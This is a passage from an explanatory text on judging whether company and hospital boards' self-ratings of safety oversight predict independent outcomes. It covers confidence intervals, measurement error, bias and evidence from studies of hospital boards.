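### Five tests for an outcome

Whoever records an independent outcome should not answer to the board, which rules out a log kept by the company's own safety department.

The board should also be unable to influence the record, and having someone else keep the record does not guarantee that. The outsiders in the Canadian study gave their ratings confidentially and had not seen the boards' answers. But each organisation had nominated its own outsiders, one from a funder and one from a service agency, and few organisations would nominate a known critic. A company can also influence an official record, for instance by settling with a regulator before the regulator makes a formal finding.

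The board must have been able to affect the outcome being compared, but other influences can hide its effect. Nicholson and colleagues point out that good managers can make a poor board look effective until those managers leave.

The evaluator also needs to know how long a board's decisions would take to affect outcomes. If a safety committee approves a better maintenance plan this year, the work may start next year and prevent a fire five years later, when half of the committee has retired. Comparing this year's rating with this year's fires would miss the effect. The evaluator should choose the delay in advance, because trying several and reporting only the best result can make a chance correlation look like a real effect.

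Finally, the event must happen often enough to tell boards apart. Suppose a well-supervised plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major fire each year and a poorly supervised plant has a 2 per cent chance. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent at the first plant and 82 per cent at the second, so the worse board is almost as likely to have a fire-free record even though its plant has twice the annual risk.

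The table applies these tests to six common outcomes. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, and an enforcement action is a formal order or penalty from a regulator. The entries are rough judgements about a typical organisation, and local rules can change them.

| Outcome | Who records it | Can the board influence the record? | Can the board affect the result? | Time to show an effect | How often it occurs |
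|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | The company, sometimes because an auditor or regulator insists | Yes, directors can resist a correction | Yes, mainly through the audit committee | One to several years | Rarely at any one company |
| Enforcement actions | The regulator | Partly, through settlements and what the company discloses | Partly, but the regulator's priorities matter too | Often several years | Rarely |
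| Inspection results | The inspector | A little, by preparing for announced visits | Yes | Months to a few years | At every inspection |
| Mortality | Doctors and public registers | Hardly for deaths, more for records of how ill patients were | Weakly, through many other people | Years | Often in hospitals, rarely elsewhere |
| Staff surveys | Staff, ideally through an outside organiser | Somewhat, if staff fear that managers can identify them | Yes | Months to a year or two | Many answers in each survey |
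| Incident reports | Staff and managers | Yes, by rewarding or punishing reports | Yes | Months to years | Often |

No outcome meets every criterion. Inspection results are probably the best choice overall, provided the evaluator uses what the inspector found at the site, such as overdue valve tests, and not a grade for leadership. An inspector who grades leadership may have read the board's self-assessment first. Mortality figures are hard to falsify, but a board has little influence over mortality. Restatements are less objective than they seem, because the directors who failed to catch an error have a say in whether the company admits it.

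### More incidents or more reports

Incident reports are the hardest of these outcomes to interpret, because their number depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events that people report

A good safety committee should reduce the number of safety events and raise the share that staff report, which have opposite effects on the number of reports. Suppose a company has 200 events in one year and staff report 30 per cent of them, making 60 reports. The next year it has 150 events and staff report 60 per cent, making 90 reports. Reports have risen by half even though events have fallen by a quarter. If a company frightened its staff into silence, reports would fall while events rose, and the fall in reports would look like an improvement in safety.

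To tell a change in reporting from a change in the number of events, the evaluator needs a second way of finding events. An outside auditor could search repair logs, medical records and sensor data from a random sample of shifts, using the same method each year, and check how many of the events found were also in the reporting system. If the auditor finds 50 events in the first year and staff had reported 15 of them, the reporting share is about 30 per cent, and dividing that year's 60 reports by 0.3 gives an estimate of 200 events. If staff had reported 30 of the 50 events found in the second year, dividing that year's 90 reports by 0.6 gives an estimate of 150.

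Such estimates are imprecise. With 50 audited events a year, the improvement in reporting in this example is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the fall in events could be. The method also assumes that an event's chance of being reported doesn't depend on how easy it is for the auditor to find. Serious events are probably both more likely to be reported and easier to find, so the auditor will overestimate the share of events reported and underestimate the total number. If that error stays about the same from year to year, the trend can still be right.

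Where an audit is impossible, the evaluator can make a rougher check by comparing near-miss reports with severe injuries, such as amputations, which are harder to hide. If near-miss reports double while severe injuries stay level or fall, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both rise, the plant may well be getting more dangerous. The evaluator should also check whether the company changed its definition of an incident or introduced an easier reporting form, since either can cause a sudden jump in reports.

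Staff surveys can help as well. In the English hospital survey, on average 86 per cent of staff agreed that their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, but only 72 per cent said they would feel safe raising a concern. If reports fall at a hospital where fewer staff feel safe raising concerns than before, the lower count is no reason to credit the board.

### Early and late outcomes

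An *early outcome* is a result close to the board's own work, such as whether bad news reaches directors in time or whether staff feel safe raising concerns. A *late outcome* is further from that work, such as deaths, losses or accidents. Early outcomes usually do better on the tests of influence, delay and frequency, but the people living near the plant care about the late ones.

A board's self-rating correlates more weakly with outcomes that are more steps removed from it. Suppose the self-rating correlates at 0.3 with how willing staff are to report problems, and that willingness correlates at 0.3 with safety. If the board's quality affects safety only through that willingness, the self-rating will correlate with safety at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In a sample of 95 boards, as in the English hospital study, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from chance. The English boards' scores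 correlated with some staff attitudes but hardly at all with the 13 safety and quality measures. This weakening could explain that pattern, but so could boards affecting staff attitudes without affecting patients.

Finding no correlation between boards' self-ratings and a late outcome is therefore weak evidence against the ratings unless the sample is large. A positive correlation is better evidence that the ratings are useful, although a halo effect or good managers could also produce it.

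An evaluator can settle a smaller claim much sooner by using an early outcome. If a safety committee says it hears of every serious incident within 48 hours, and dated messages show that it heard of only five out of eight in that time, its claim is false even if nobody was hurt in the following ten years. If it heard of all eight in that time, its claim is true, but to conclude that anyone is safer, the evaluator needs separate evidence that organisations whose committees hear bad news sooner go on to have fewer injuries.

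## Calculating whether the ratings predict the outcomes

An evaluator who has a self-rating and an outcome for each board can calculate r in a minute on a spreadsheet. Deciding how far to trust the result takes longer, because luck, poor measures and several kinds of bias can change it. The boards and figures in the worked examples are invented, but the figures are realistic in size.

### How precise the correlation is

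Suppose 95 boards, the number in the English hospital study, rate their oversight of safety, and the ratings correlate at 0.20 with inspection scores a year later. Another 95 similar boards would have produced a somewhat different correlation. A *95 per cent confidence interval* gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true correlation.

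The usual calculation converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n boards, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.203 and the standard error is 0.104. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to a correlation gives an interval from about 0.00 to 0.39. The ratings could therefore be useless, or the higher-rated of two boards could be the better one about 63 times in 100.

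The same scale shows how many boards a study needs. *Power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant correlation if a true one of a given size exists, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. Cuperlovic-Culf, Surendra and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis*, give a formula that comes to this at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

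n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

| True correlation | Boards needed for 80% power | Chance that 95 boards reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 780 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 194 | 49% |
| 0.30 | 85 | 84% |
| 0.40 | 47 | 98% |

If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 95 boards is about as likely to miss it as to find it.

May, Ketchum and Looney, in *Simplified Tools for Sample Size Determination for Correlation Coefficient Inference*, looked at 111 articles with correlation results that clinical journals published in 2014, and none justified its sample size. They also warn that a sample just large enough for 80 per cent power usually gives a confidence interval too wide to be useful. For example, six cases are enough to detect a correlation of 0.9, but the interval then runs from 0.33 to 0.99. They suggest choosing the sample size by how narrow the interval should be. An evaluator would need about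 357 boards to estimate a correlation of 0.20 to within 0.1. Many sectors don't have that many comparable boards, so the evaluator may have to accept a wide interval and report it.

When most ratings bunch near the top of the scale, a few low-scoring boards can determine r almost by themselves. Spearman's rank correlation reduces this problem by replacing each score with its rank. At a correlation of 0.20, its standard error is only about 1 per cent larger than that of r.

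### How unreliable measures hide a real relation

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between boards. The rest is error, and error weakens any correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose that boards' true opinions of themselves correlate at 0.40 with true safety. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the outcomes 0.5, the evaluator will on average find a correlation of only 0.40 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.22. A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for ratings. Averaging six directors' answers would produce it if a fifth of the variation in single answers came from differences between boards.

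Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, show how measurement error can create a false disagreement between studies. In their example, two researchers each test 3,000 people on the same two mental abilities. The abilities correlate at 0.50 in both samples, but the first researcher finds a correlation of 0.45 and the second finds 0.30, because the second used shorter and less reliable tests.

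Outcome data can be unreliable even when they come from official records. According to Harvard Gazette's *Mixed messages* (2010), the surgeon David Shahian found it troubling that four ways of calculating hospital-wide death rates gave such different results. *Are mortality rates for different operations related* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) points out that, outside heart surgery, most hospitals do too few operations of any one kind for that operation's death rate to be reliable. Combining several operations gives more data, but this helps only if hospitals that are good at one tend to be good at the others. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* cites evidence that a hospital's performance on one standard of care predicts its performance on another poorly or not at all.

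In the invented study of 95 boards, measurement error cuts the chance of detecting the relation between ratings and outcomes from 98 to 57 per cent. To reach 80 per cent power, the evaluator would need about 160 boards instead of 47. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the ratings do not predict the outcomes, since the study could easily have missed a real relation.

A null result is still informative. If 95 boards give an r of exactly zero, the confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20. At the same reliabilities, this rules out a true correlation above about 0.37, which is evidence against the claim that directors judge their own boards very accurately.

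An evaluator can claim that the relation is negligible only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation lies entirely within a narrow band around zero, such as −0.1 to 0.1. This requires about 385 boards even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* covers the usual *equivalence test*. That test requires only the 90 per cent interval to lie inside the band, but still needs about 270 boards.

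An evaluator can also reverse the formula by dividing the observed 0.22 by √0.30 to recover 0.40. This removes a bias but adds no information, because it also widens the interval. With 95 boards, an interval of 0.02 to 0.40 becomes 0.03 to 0.74.

The correction needs a reliability estimate that reflects whether other directors of the same board would have given a similar score. Cronbach's alpha is unsuitable because it measures internal consistency. Using an alpha of 0.9 instead of the between-director reliability of 0.6 would give a corrected correlation of 0.33, which is too low.

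The right correction also depends on who will use the result. A researcher who studies directors' insight can correct for errors in both measures. A shareholder has to use the published rating, errors included, so the calculation should correct only for errors in the outcome measure, which gives 0.22/√0.5, or about 0.31.

A narrow range of boards lowers the correlation too. If only well-run boards take part and their ratings vary half as much as those of boards in general, a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.21.

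### Correlations that arise for other reasons

Errors that are unrelated to each other make a correlation too small. Errors that ratings and outcomes share can produce one from nothing.

*Shared-source bias* is correlation that arises because the same people supplied both the rating and the outcome. Suppose directors rate both their oversight of safety and how safe the company is. If general contentment accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.40 even if oversight is unrelated to safety.

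Some researchers look for this bias statistically. Asahak and colleagues added a factor to their model of the Australian questionnaire that could influence all 38 items at once. The items' links to their own dimensions weakened by only 0.07 on average, although two items on whether the board assesses its directors and committee chairs weakened by 0.35 and 0.42. They concluded that shared method was not a serious problem. But all their data came from directors, so the check can't show how the ratings would relate to anyone else's records. They recommended using several kinds of rater. Taking the outcome from a separate source is more dependable. If directors are the only source, an evaluator can take the ratings from half of each board and the outcome from the other half. This removes the effect of one person's mood but not of beliefs that the whole board shares.

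*Reverse causation*, such as the halo effect in Staw's experiment, can create a correlation even if directors rate their board before the outcome period, because they remember earlier years. Suppose ratings correlate at 0.5 with last year's safety record because directors infer the board's quality from it, and last year's record correlates at 0.6 with next year's. The ratings will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with next year's record, even if the directors know nothing else about safety.

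The evaluator can adjust for the earlier record with a *partial correlation*. If a is the correlation between rating and outcome, b the correlation between rating and earlier record, and c the correlation between outcome and earlier record, the adjusted figure is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

If the evaluator finds a correlation of 0.40 between the ratings and next year's accident record, adjusting for last year's record reduces it to about 0.14. An insurer that already has the accident record would gain little from the self-assessment. But this adjustment can be too severe a test of the board. If good oversight produced last year's good record, adjusting for that record removes part of the effect the evaluator is looking for.

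Differences in size and resources require the same formula. A rich company can afford experienced directors and new equipment, so its board may rate itself highly and its plants may be safe without either causing the other. If resources correlate at 0.4 with ratings and at 0.5 with safety, they alone produce a correlation of 0.20 between ratings and safety, which adjusting for resources would reduce to zero.

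In practice, the evaluator might have only a rough measure of resources, such as annual revenue. If that measure has a reliability of 0.6, the adjusted correlation is still about 0.09, which someone could mistake for an effect of the board. Schmidt and Hunter describe a real case in which tests of specific abilities, such as spatial ability, seemed to improve predictions of job performance beyond a test of general ability. The improvement disappeared after correction for measurement error. They warn that with several predictors the bias can go in either direction. It is therefore safer to also compare boards of similar size and wealth directly than to rely on the adjustment alone.

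Boards that decline to answer can create a correlation as well. Suppose an evaluator invites 160 boards, and ratings have no relation to results:

| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rating | 40 | 40 |
| Low self-rating | 40 | 40 |

Now suppose that 30 of the boards that rate themselves highly but have bad results refuse to take part, because the comparison would embarrass them. The response rate is still 81 per cent, but the correlation among the remaining 130 boards is 0.30.

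Because the outcomes are independent, the evaluator has them for all 160 boards and can see that the refusals have skewed the sample. All 30 boards that refused had bad results, compared with 50 of the 130 that answered. The next step is to choose some of the refusers at random and try hard to get each one to fill in a short form. If the evaluator chooses ten and all of them answer, each can count as three boards, which restores the original table and its correlation of zero.

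Testing many outcomes at once also produces false positives. *Measurement Malaise in Strategic Management Studies* (Dalton and Aguinis, 2013) reports correlations between the share of a company that its officers and directors own and total shareholder return, which is the change in the share price plus dividends. The correlations were 0.036, −0.004 and 0.022 over one, three and five years, and 0.18 over ten years, which Dalton and Aguinis called notable. Ownership may take ten years to matter, but the ten-year result could also be a false positive, and a reader can't tell whether anyone would have predicted it before seeing the other three figures.

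Besides the main outcome named in advance, an evaluator can test others with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The evaluator lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 × its position ÷ the number of tests. The last p-value at or below its limit passes, along with every smaller one. Suppose five outcomes give p-values of 0.008, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. Three are below 0.05, but their limits are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so only the first result passes.

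### What earlier research makes plausible

Dalton and Aguinis recommend starting with the *base rate*, the typical size of the correlation in earlier research on the question. The researcher then checks whether the outcome and the predictor measure what matters, and tests whether better measures explain more than the old ones did. If they do, the researcher raises the base rate for the next study.

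Characteristics of corporate boards tend to correlate very weakly with company performance. Four meta-analyses of board independence and financial performance found average correlations between 0.015 and 0.068. Having a chief executive who also chairs the board correlated with performance at −0.041. None of these studies used self-ratings, so they are only a rough guide, but an evaluator who finds a correlation of 0.30 between ratings and accidents should suspect an error before reporting it.

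Dalton and Aguinis blame poor measures for much of the weakness. A high return on assets, for example, doesn't necessarily make money for shareholders. When Dalton and Aguinis used total shareholder return instead, the correlation with independence rose to 0.133. Independence also varies little between large American companies, since about 84 per cent of the directors on an average S&P 500 board were independent.

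Their other results are less convincing. Having one person as both chief executive and chair correlated at 0.19 with the share of votes that shareholders withheld from directors. But a withheld vote is an opinion about the board, and some shareholders may withhold votes because one person holds both jobs. Correlations stayed close to zero in two other attempts, one using a stricter measure of independence and the other using the shares that institutions own. Better measures can reveal a relation, but these results don't justify assuming that every weak correlation hides a strong one.

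An evaluator can combine the base rate with new data by weighting each by its precision. Suppose earlier research suggests that true correlations of this kind average 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The study of 95 boards found 0.20, with a standard error of 0.104. Each figure's weight is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error, which is about 156 for the earlier research and 92 for the study. The combined estimate is about 0.10. Someone who thinks self-ratings are quite unlike board independence could choose a larger standard deviation for the earlier figure, which would move the estimate closer to 0.20.

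### One board and rare accidents

A shareholder or neighbour usually wants to know about one board, but a correlation between ratings and outcomes cannot be calculated for just one. The evidence may be that board's claim of good oversight and three years without a serious accident.

Suppose a well-supervised plant averages 0.2 serious accidents a year and a poorly supervised one averages 0.5. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in t years is

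e^(−rate × t)

The chance of three quiet years is 0.55 at the safer plant and 0.22 at the other, so a quiet record is only about 2.5 times as likely at the safer plant. If good and poor supervision seemed equally likely at first, the record raises the chance of good supervision from 50 to about 71 per cent. If only one plant in five is well supervised, the chance rises from 20 to about 38 per cent.

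A single accident would be even less informative. The chance of exactly one accident in three years is 0.33 at either plant, so even an accident that makes the national news might not help anyone tell which kind of board was in charge.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about ten years without an incident at the plant, and by then many of the directors would have left. At annual rates of 1 and 2 per cent, as in the earlier example of major fires, it would take about 300 years.

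Without two specific rates to compare, an evaluator can use the *rule of three*. If no event has happened in n cases, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read of complication rates of zero, provided n is over 30. For accidents over time, n is the number of years, and the minimum of 30 doesn't apply because an accident can happen at any moment. Three years without an accident are compatible with a rate of up to about one a year. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule by saying that after no events among n patients, three could quite possibly occur among another n.

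The upper limit is a worst case, but some decisions need a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n). After 100 patients without a cardiac arrest, the rule of three gives a limit of 3 per cent and their formula gives an estimate of 0.4 per cent. However, the formula is risky for judging improvement. In one of their examples, the national risk of an avoidable death from sepsis is 1 in 100, and a hospital that changed its procedures has had no such deaths in 50 patients. They estimate the new risk at 0.8 per cent and take this to suggest a reduction, but a hospital still at the national risk would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no deaths in 50 patients.

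Records from similar organisations make a better starting point. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available information when the event hasn't yet occurred, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. Suppose similar plants average 0.3 accidents a year, and vary enough that this average should count as much as five years of the plant's own record. After three years without an accident, the estimate falls from 0.3 to (5 × 0.3 + 0)/(5 + 3), or about 0.19 accidents a year.

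In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) tested whether hospitals with no recent deaths from an operation go on to have lower death rates. For each of five high-risk operations, they found American hospitals where no Medicare patient had died after the operation in three years, then compared their death rates in the following year with those of all other hospitals. The rates showed no statistically significant difference for four of the operations. For the fifth, removal of pancreatic cancer, the hospitals with no earlier deaths had a higher death rate, 11.2 per cent compared with 8.7 per cent elsewhere.

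The likely reason is size, since hospitals with no deaths had done fewer of each of the five operations, according to MDedge's *Hospitals With Zero Mortality For a Procedure Had Fewer Cases*. At a death rate of 8.7 per cent, a hospital that does ten operations has a 40 per cent chance of no deaths, while one that does 50 has about a 1 per cent chance. A company with one small plant can likewise have a perfect record mainly because it has had few opportunities for an accident. An evaluator should compare accidents per hour worked or per tonne produced, and expect both the best and the worst rates to come from small companies.

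More frequent events give much clearer evidence about one board. Suppose the safer plant averages 4 minor gas releases a year and the other averages 10, the same ratio as before. If an inspectorate records 12 releases at a plant in three years, the count favours its being the safer plant by about 1,100 to 1. Real releases tend to come in clusters, so the true odds are lower. Plants with few minor releases may also still have serious accidents. Even strong evidence that the plant is safe doesn't show whether the board, the managers or the equipment made it so.

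### Which conclusion each result permits

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Positive correlation with the whole interval above zero, from separate sources, earlier ratings and one outcome named in advance, still present after adjustment | The ratings help to predict which boards do better, to the extent that r indicates |
| Interval that includes both zero and useful correlations | The study can't tell whether the ratings are useful |
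| Interval entirely within a narrow band around zero | These ratings are of almost no use for ranking boards on this outcome |
| Positive correlation that disappears after adjustment for the earlier record | The ratings add little to the record |
| Positive correlation only where the same people supplied both measures | The ratings have no independent support |
| One significant result among many outcomes | Someone should test that outcome again on new boards |
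| One board with a few years free of rare accidents | Good oversight is slightly more likely than before |

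## What the comparison shows in hospitals

Hospitals offer the most direct test of boards' opinions, because researchers have surveyed hundreds of hospital boards, and other organisations measure the care patients receive. But few studies have combined the two kinds of data. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) screened more than 15,000 titles and abstracts for research on what hospital managers and boards do about quality. Only five of the 19 studies that qualified included objective measures of care or its results, such as death rates.

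Researchers have asked board members for two kinds of opinion that are easy to confuse. A chair who says that the hospital gives better care than most is rating the hospital, while directors who say that they oversee care well are rating the board. Board members can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a board that has just taken over a failing hospital may oversee it well and know that its care is poor.

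### Chairs' opinions of their hospitals

*Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) reports the best-known survey. According to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009), Jha and Epstein began with 3,410 American nonprofit hospitals and their 2007 scores for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They drew a random sample of 1,000, with extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths, and 722 board chairs replied.

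The board chairs of more than half of the low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital's quality was above average, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015). About half would have been wrong if they had guessed at random, so these chairs did no better than chance.

Some chairs of low-scoring hospitals may have had good reason to rate them above average. The scores covered 19 practices in treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and a hospital that does badly on those could still be good at surgery or childbirth. But more than two-thirds of all the chairs said they were somewhat or very familiar with these scores or a similar national set. A chair who knew that the hospital scored near the bottom would need good evidence from elsewhere to call it above average.

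Chairs of weak hospitals tend to overrate them, but chairs' opinions could still help rank hospitals if nearly all chairs of the best hospitals said theirs were above average.

Jha and colleagues later repeated the survey in England, where 132 of 171 chairs replied, and published the results in 2013. They found that English chairs "tend to greatly overestimate the quality performance of their hospitals", as American chairs did. According to Becker's Hospital Review, nearly a third of the English chairs said their board members had substantial experience in quality of care, compared with 19 per cent of the Americans, but this greater expertise doesn't seem to have prevented the overestimates.

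Boards in the Australian state of Victoria were at least as confident. In a 2012 survey, virtually all respondents thought the care at their health service was as good as, or better than, the typical service's. Duckett, in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*, calls this a mathematical impossibility. That is slightly too strong, because nearly all the services could be about as good as the typical one if they differed very little. But Duckett plausibly attributes the result to managers not giving boards adequate information. A government-commissioned review developed a standard board report, with about 70 additional indicators proposed for it.

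An evaluator can use the same idea to test a single board. Each director writes down where the hospital ranks on a published measure, such as infections, and the evaluator checks the answers against the actual ranking. This tests whether directors know how their hospital compares with others, which they need to know to oversee it. The result is available the same day.

### Boards' opinions of themselves

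Hospital boards also think well of their own work. Baker and colleagues (2010) surveyed 79 Canadian organisations, and 55 per cent of the chairs rated their board very or extremely effective at overseeing quality and safety, while another 40 per cent chose "somewhat effective". Yet only 43 per cent of the boards addressed quality and safety at every meeting. Parand and colleagues, who report these figures, list no outcomes from the survey to compare with the ratings.

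Joshi and Hines (2006) compared ratings with an outcome in a study of 30 American hospitals. Chief executives rated their board's engagement in quality at 7.58 out of 10 on average, and chairs rated it at 8.10. Engagement correlated at 0.44 with how fast the respondents thought the hospital was improving, but the same people supplied both figures. It also correlated at 0.41 with a separate measure of whether patients received appropriate care. However, the reported p-value of 0.07 implies that only about 20 hospitals were included in that calculation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

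The largest test of boards' self-ratings, *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?*, covers 334 board members at 95 English trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. It uses regression to estimate how much each outcome differed between boards one point apart on the overall questionnaire score, after adjusting for the trust's size and type and the share of the board that replied. One point is a large difference, roughly 1.4 standard deviations of the boards' scores, based on the published standard errors.

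The table gives nine of the results, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors. An index of 100 means the hospital had as many deaths or readmissions as expected for its patients. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that spreads easily in hospitals, and "never events" are serious errors that proper precautions should always prevent.

| Outcome | Change per point of board score | 95% interval |
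|---|---|---|
| Staff who would feel safe raising a concern (%) | +1.26 | 0.2 to 2.3 |
| Staff confident that the trust would address it (%) | +1.41 | −0.1 to 2.9 |
| Staff who say the trust blames or punishes people for errors (%) | −0.55 | −1.4 to 0.3 |
| Hospital deaths (index) | −1.43 | −4.3 to 1.4 |
| Deaths after surgery with complications (index) | −3.84 | −11.6 to 3.9 |
| Readmissions within 28 days (index) | −0.41 | −2.3 to 1.4 |
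| *C. difficile* infections per 10,000 stays | +0.43 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| MRSA infections per 10,000 stays | +0.03 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Never events | −0.02 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Staff felt somewhat safer raising concerns at trusts whose boards rated themselves higher, with a coefficient equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The correlation between boards' self-ratings and staff confidence that the trust would act was about 0.19, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Both links were strongest for the questionnaire's contextual dimension, as might be expected, since it covers the organisation's culture, including willingness to speak up.

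The researchers also point out that all nine staff measures leaned in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the same staff answered all nine questions, and a trust with contented staff will tend to do well on all of them. Even the best result is not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for nine tests, since its p-value is about 0.024 and the limit is 0.006. The link between boards' self-ratings and staff attitudes is therefore promising, but it should be tested again on new trusts.

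The patient outcomes show no clear pattern. Trusts with higher-scoring boards did slightly better on all six measures of mortality, but those measures count many of the same deaths. These trusts did slightly worse on all four infection rates. The *C. difficile* result came closest to statistical significance, but with this many outcomes, one result that close is likely by chance.

### Two ways to read the English results

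One possible interpretation is that boards' self-ratings are a poor guide to the quality of care. Directors who describe their board as well informed and strategic may mostly be reporting that they like working together, which is no reason to expect fewer infections among patients.

The study may instead have been too small, and the outcomes too indirectly tied to the board's work, to show a link. The interval for hospital deaths supports this. At a hospital where 1,000 deaths are expected in a year, it ranges from 43 fewer deaths to 14 more for each additional point of board score. Even the middle of that range, 14 fewer deaths, would matter a great deal, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect it.

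Mortality also depends heavily on things other than the board's competence. In the same regression, large non-teaching trusts had a mortality index about 12 points higher than teaching trusts, nearly nine times the estimated effect of a one-point difference in board score. The researchers add that their outcome measures may have been too crude, that boards may take time to affect care, and that a trust's performance may change how it is governed.

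Both readings are partly right. Whether boards affect patient safety is still an open question, but under either reading, boards' self-ratings are a poor way to choose a hospital. The most favourable correlation between self-ratings and hospital mortality that fits the data is about 0.3. Even then, after allowing for size and type, the hospital with the higher-rated board would have the lower death rate in only about 60 of 100 pairs.

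*Overseeing oversight*, by Mannion, Davies and colleagues, describes another English study, in which Emslie (2007) gave the questionnaire to boards at 21 trusts. It found no link between scores and clinical productivity, but some associations with financial performance. The halo effect would produce a link with finances, because boards see accounts regularly and most directors can read them, so they know whether the trust is in surplus when they rate themselves.

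In *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards*, Chambers, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked board members how much their board emphasised different purposes, such as holding executives to account. They compared the answers with the leadership ratings given to each trust by the Care Quality Commission, the English health inspectorate. Board members at more highly rated trusts reported a stronger emphasis on every purpose, and the difference was largest for holding executives to account.

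This result is more positive, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 20 per cent of those surveyed replied, giving 381 responses from 139 trusts, an average of fewer than three per trust. Board members also normally know how the inspectorate has rated them, so the rating may have influenced their answers. The rating itself is an opinion about leadership, not a measure of patients' safety.

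Chambers and colleagues also watched a public board meeting at each of six trusts. One meeting was stage-managed, with little cross-questioning, and at two others the outside directors offered little challenge. The other three were livelier, though challenge was nearly always friendly. Directors may save their harder questions for private meetings, but an evaluator who had only the questionnaires would not know to ask whether they do.

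### Whether questions about practice work better

Jiang and colleagues (2009) instead asked mostly about specific practices. Chief executives and hospital presidents at 490 American hospitals reported what their boards did. The researchers compared the answers with 20 measures of whether patients received recommended care and with a combined score for mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The table shows the figures Parand and colleagues give for nine of the practices. Higher care scores and lower mortality scores are better.

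| Board practice | Care score, with / without | Mortality score, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8 / 80.2 | 6.2 / 7.9 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8 / 80.3 | 6.6 / 7.9 |
| Helps set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2 / 80.9 | 6.4 / 7.7 |
| Has a specific item on quality at meetings | 83.2 / 78.5 | 6.5 / 8.6 |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality | 83.1 / 80.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
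| Receives reports of corrective action after adverse events | 82.5 / 81.8 | 7.0 / 6.6 |
| Takes part in approving doctors' credentials | 82.8 / 81.5 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Briefs new members on quality | 82.9 / 81.7 | 6.8 / 7.0 |
| Educates members about quality | 82.8 / 81.9 | 7.0 / 6.9 |

The first five practices were associated with significantly better care and lower mortality. A sixth, tracking results on a dashboard with national benchmarks, was too. The last four had no significant link with either measure. Chance alone would rarely produce so many positive results. The pattern also counts against a simple halo effect, because a chief executive who was merely proud of the hospital would probably have claimed more board training as well.

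Hospitals with a quality committee had a mortality score 22 per cent lower than those without one, but this doesn't show that the committees save lives. The difference is far larger than a group of directors could plausibly achieve by meeting. Larger, richer or better-managed hospitals may be more likely both to have such a committee and to keep patients alive. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict which hospitals do better, because a practice can be a useful sign of quality without causing it.

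Other American surveys link some of the same practices to better results. Vaughn and colleagues (2006) studied 413 hospitals and found better results on an index of deaths, illness and complications where the board spent more than a quarter of its time on quality. Results were also better where the board received a formal report on quality and tied executives' pay partly to improvement. Jha and Epstein found that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to review quality data regularly and to have a quality committee.

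The chairs in their survey also answered both a general self-rating and a factual question, so the two can be roughly compared. HealthLeaders Media reports how the answers differed between hospitals with high and low scores. The last column is calculated as if there were equal numbers of each and someone guessed "high" whenever the chair answered yes.

| Chair's answer | High-scoring hospitals | Low-scoring hospitals | Correct guesses in 100 |
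|---|---|---|---|
| The board has moderate or substantial expertise in quality | 87% | 66% | about 60 |
| The board considers quality when it evaluates the chief executive | 60% | 30% | 65 |

The factual question did slightly better, but the difference is small and could be chance. Both figures also overstate how well the questions work, because they compare hospitals at the two ends of the range. Hospitals near the middle are much harder to tell apart. Jha and Epstein said they could not confirm a causal link, and a good chief executive might both improve care and get the board interested in it.

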